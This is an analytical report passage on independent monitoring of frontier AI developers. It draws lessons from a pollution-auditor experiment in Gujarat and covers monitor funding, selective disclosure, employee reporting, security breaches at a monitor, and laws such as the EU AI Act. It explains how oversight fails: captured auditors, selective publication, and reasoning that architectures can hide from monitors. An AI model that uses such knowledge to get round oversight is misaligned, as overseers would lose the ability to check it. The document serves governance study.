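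Inspectors could also make declared chips less useful for a distributed run. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. A link that carries one megabyte per second can send about 250,000 tokens of text per second but would need more than nine days to send the 800 gigabytes of changes once. Ansari considers such limits speculative if manufacturers have to build them into chips, and near-term if they apply to equipment outside the chips. The limits could become less effective as distributed training improves, because newer methods send less data.

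Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if manufacturers and inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, monitors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. The chips already sold would be the hardest to find, and monitors would have to look for them with satellite images, old sales records and interviews until those chips wore out or became too slow to matter.

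## Payment, selection, reprisals and legal duties

A monitor with good methods may still write a misleading report if it depends on the developer for its income or its next assignment. The best experimental evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how factories got their pollution auditors and measured the effect on the audits and on the pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

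### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court ruled in 1996 that plants likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sent the readings to the state regulator. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, which could withdraw it for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

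The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
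4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also visited plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that anyone might check their work. At those plants, 29% of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the result can't be due to the new system attracting better firms.

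About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

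The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. But the readings that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no back-checks, and would still gain from a reputation for leniency if assignment weren't random.

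The most useful finding for AI is that the same firms behaved differently under different incentives, so who pays a monitor matters even if it has a good reputation. The effect would probably not be the same size in AI, since there is no sign that AI evaluators make up measurements. A monitor that wants to stay on good terms with a developer is more likely to soften a sentence or leave out a question, which is harder to detect than a false number.

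Back-checks work when a second team can measure the same thing. Another team can rerun a model test, but nobody can compare a judgement such as "the risk is very low" with a true value and pay a bonus for accuracy. Back-checks are also less likely to reach a distorted finding when there are few of them. If each finding has an independent 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked, while a monitor that slants one conclusion a year has a 20% chance.

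Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while only a handful of organisations can assess the leading AI developers. These organisations also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. Finally, Gujarat's regulator could shut plants down, which gave them a reason to clean up. A truthful report about an AI developer may change little if nobody who reads it can impose a penalty.

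### Who pays and chooses AI monitors

AI developers mostly choose their own monitors, as Gujarat's plants did, but don't always pay them. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations and tells donors that it can't accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Not relying on developers' money makes it easier for METR to publish something a developer dislikes.

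METR is not fully independent, because it needs a developer's permission to see internal records and developers give it free use of their models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditors who publish an unfavourable report may wonder whether they will lose business. A non-profit like METR could lose its access in the same way, and would then have much less to report.

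Anthropic has a closer financial relationship with another of its monitors. In September 2026 it announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, would work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this work, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, so a critical report could put more than the evaluation fee at risk. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its announcement. It said that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, but that it was paying directly because the work was urgent and no settled funding system existed.

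Letting a developer choose its monitor can distort the public record even if every monitor is honest. Suppose a safety claim is false, and each monitor has a 30% chance of missing the problem. If the monitors' errors are independent, a developer that can try three in turn and publish only a clean report has a 66% chance of getting one. Readers who see only the published report will think the chance of a mistake was 30%.

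Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent this kind of shopping. They also recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. An evaluator who used to work for a developer may still own its shares, and one who hopes to work there later may avoid offending it.

### Pooled and public funding

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, that would cover a year of auditing at one of their two highest levels, with money left over for audits of smaller developers. An independent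 non-profit would run the fund, partly because competitors that pool money can run into antitrust law. Assessors would switch to assessing a different company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

This plan would introduce the first two changes made in Gujarat, random assignment and central payment, if the fund drew assessors by lot. It would still need back-checks. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" that could provide them. It would be modelled on the body that supervises American accounting firms and could withdraw a monitor's accreditation.

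The plan has several weaknesses. If contributions are voluntary, a company can stop paying after a bad report. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to set up the fund, but the forum's members are the companies to be assessed. A developer that rents its computing power has little capital spending, so the formula would have to count rent too. The fund can appoint an assessor, but only a contract or a law can make the developer open its files.

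Government licensing is the other main proposal. Fathom, a policy non-profit, wants governments to license "independent verification organisations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the big laboratories for revenue could start "rubber-stamping stuff". He is probably right about the danger, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that a licence may not be enough to prevent it. The auditors there already had licences, and could lose them for lying. If developers can choose and pay their licensed monitors, the monitors still have their main incentive to be lenient.

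Full public funding would make monitors financially dependent on the government instead of on developers. President Trump has praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and does not want to slow the industry, so an agency under his administration might choose lenient monitors. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments alone have the technical expertise or can move quickly enough. Mixed funding seems safer than a single source, because a monitor with several large funders could lose one and keep operating.

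### What to infer from silence

Readers often have to interpret the absence of a report. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that silence should count as bad news. Suppose ten developers have received safety scores from 1 to 10, one each, and may either publish their score or say nothing. If all of them stay silent, readers will assume the average, 5.5, so the developers with scores of 6 or more will publish. Readers will then assume 3 for the silent developers, so those with 4 and 5 will publish too. This continues until only the developer with a score of 1 is silent, and readers can infer its score.

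The argument holds only if readers know that each developer has a score, developers can easily publish their scores, and nobody can publish a false one. AI assessments often don't meet the first condition. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for example, a company could withdraw without readers learning that it had taken part.

Suppose a fifth of 100 developers have a serious problem, and 50 of the 100 let in a monitor who always finds such problems. The 40 with clean reports publish them, and the 10 with bad reports withdraw silently. Of the 60 silent developers, the 10 that withdrew and 10 of the 50 that were never assessed have a problem. Readers can't tell which silent developers withdrew, so they can only infer that each has a 33% chance of having a problem, not much higher than the 20% for developers in general. If every assessment had been announced at the start, readers would know that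 all 10 developers that withdrew had a problem.

Developers can also have good reasons for silence. A report may be late because the monitor is short of staff, or a developer may refuse to publish because it can't separate the findings from its trade secrets. If some silent developers have such reasons, the inference weakens further. A public start date, an expected publication date and a short explanation of any missing report would help readers tell these cases apart.

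By early November 2026, METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its posts, included summaries of tests that METR had run on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. It had no summary for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September. It would be unreasonable to treat this gap as evidence against Astra, because it has several possible explanations. OpenAI may not have asked for a test, METR may have lacked the time, or the results may be somewhere else, since the list also omits METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

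Unmarked redactions cause a similar problem inside a report. When a black bar covers a paragraph, readers can lower their confidence in the conclusion that depends on it and ask the monitor whether the missing text matters. If the developer removes the paragraph without a mark, the report looks complete and readers don't know to do either. Stating the number of removals would be an easy improvement, even where their positions are sensitive.

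The Gujarat data suggest that a missing report can be informative when readers know who owed one. Around 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no audit in a given year, although the penalty could be closure. Some had changed their products or disputed that the rule applied to them. But Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants tended not to submit under the old system. The regulator had a list of eligible plants, so it could have started its inspections with those that hadn't submitted.

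### Employees who talk to monitors

Employees may know about problems that no monitor has thought to ask about. Whether one of them speaks up depends on how many know and how safe they feel. If ten people know about a problem and each has a 10% chance of telling a monitor, the monitor has a 65% chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each person's chance to 2%, the monitor's chance falls to 18%.

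Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

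Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work, had asked the company to remove it, and had later opened a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It says all three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter, but it did not say what the breach was.

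The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with that researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's investigation under contract. Balesni had sent Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' written reasoning visible to people, and says he removed company secrets from it and had permission to discuss it. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

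Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. OpenAI may have found a serious leak that it can't describe without making it worse, or it may have used a minor breach to remove critics. Some of the chats that might have cleared the researchers or proved OpenAI's case have disappeared. A company could avoid this by giving staff an approved channel for talking to monitors, with an encrypted record that an agreed third party would open only in a dispute.

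The effect on other employees is the same whichever account is true. Korbak and Balesni both say that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. Their claim is second-hand and they have a grievance, but it's plausible, because staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure they won't do the same. In a letter quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, which is a reasonable request even if the dismissals were justified. One of their fears has not come true, since METR was among the four assessors OpenAI named in November.

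Even under clear rules, an employee who thinks a new design will make a model impossible to monitor may be unable to explain why without revealing a trade secret. A model's architecture can determine how much of its reasoning it writes down, and therefore how well anyone can monitor it. The three OpenAI researchers had raised concerns about this. Anthropic's staff may not share model architectures with METR, which the company says have a high risk of leaking.

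Whistleblower laws offer only partial protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large AI developers from punishing employees for reporting certain catastrophic dangers or breaches of that law, but it covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects reports to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the authority to act. It doesn't name outside evaluators, so an engineer who tells METR about the same danger would have to rely on other laws, the company's own policy or METR's contract. Legislators could close this gap by adding licensed monitors to the list of protected recipients and requiring them to keep trade secrets confidential. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

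### The secrets monitors hold

Developers have reason to worry about what happens to information after a monitor receives it. On 31 August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, a METR researcher running AI agents on a personal cloud server accidentally exposed a key to METR's general account for using AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that attackers used the key for three weeks. A developer had supplied the credits for free, and The Stack quotes METR's explanation that it had no natural limit on spending because it wasn't paying. Error messages didn't alert METR either, because it was used to spurious ones from its large evaluations.

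In May, other attackers spent some time probing METR's public systems for internal data, and METR learned from a tip-off that it was a target. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. A security consultant checked METR's findings on the stolen key and looked for further damage. This review is stronger evidence than METR's word alone, but METR chose the consultant, and the conclusion is still a claim that something didn't happen. It warrants the same caution as a similar claim from a developer.

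METR has since tightened its rules on keeping credentials or data on personal devices, and it now reviews applications before researchers put them online. It already protected confidential work more strictly. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes phishing-resistant logins, a list of approved devices, and controls that let researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. The stolen key was for public models, so the attack didn't test these controls.

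Sharing a secret with more monitors creates more places where it can leak. If a developer shares the same secret with five organisations and each has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach that year is almost 10%. Rotating assessors, as Koivula and Tlaie recommend, would increase the number of people who have seen the secret. Having monitors work on site reduces this risk but gives the developer more control over what they can see and keep.

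### What the law requires

Most of the access described so far depends on the developer's consent. Only some laws on advanced AI change this, and the maximum penalties for a big company differ by a factor of hundreds between laws.

| Law or agreement | Status in November 2026 | Must a developer admit an outside monitor? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Yes, if the European Commission decides to evaluate a model; it may appoint independent experts | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
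| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No; large developers have to describe how they use outside evaluators | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No; large developers have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | No; it encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | None |

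The EU has the strongest powers of the four. The Commission can demand documents and, if these are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can require access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and fine a developer that refuses. But the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so it may not reach a research model that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

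The larger the fine, the less often a monitor would have to catch violations to deter them. Suppose a violation saves a developer $100 million, and the developer loses this gain if caught. A $1 million fine would deter the violation only if the chance of detection exceeded 99%. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, and a chance of about 14% would be enough. Both fines are upper limits, and a regulator may well impose less.

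California has since begun to regulate the monitors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. CNBC reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bills. A registry makes it easier to identify monitors and hold them responsible for bad work, but registration alone does not give them the right to enter a company. In July 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. It would bring independent verification organisations into federal law. OpenAI has said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments.

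The one-page White House accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". ITPro reports that OpenAI has cited it as a reason for its embedded assessments, so the accord may have made the company slower to abandon them. It can't have been the original reason, because Sam Altman promised on 12 September, more than two weeks before the signing, to admit outside evaluators.

Courts can impose a monitor on a company that has broken the law. Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement over its emissions software required it to accept an independent compliance monitor, approved by the US Department of Justice, for three years. California is asking a court to order changes at OpenAI, and could seek a similar condition if it wins or settles. Such a monitor would not lose its access for writing an unfavourable report, but it would start work only after the harm had been done.
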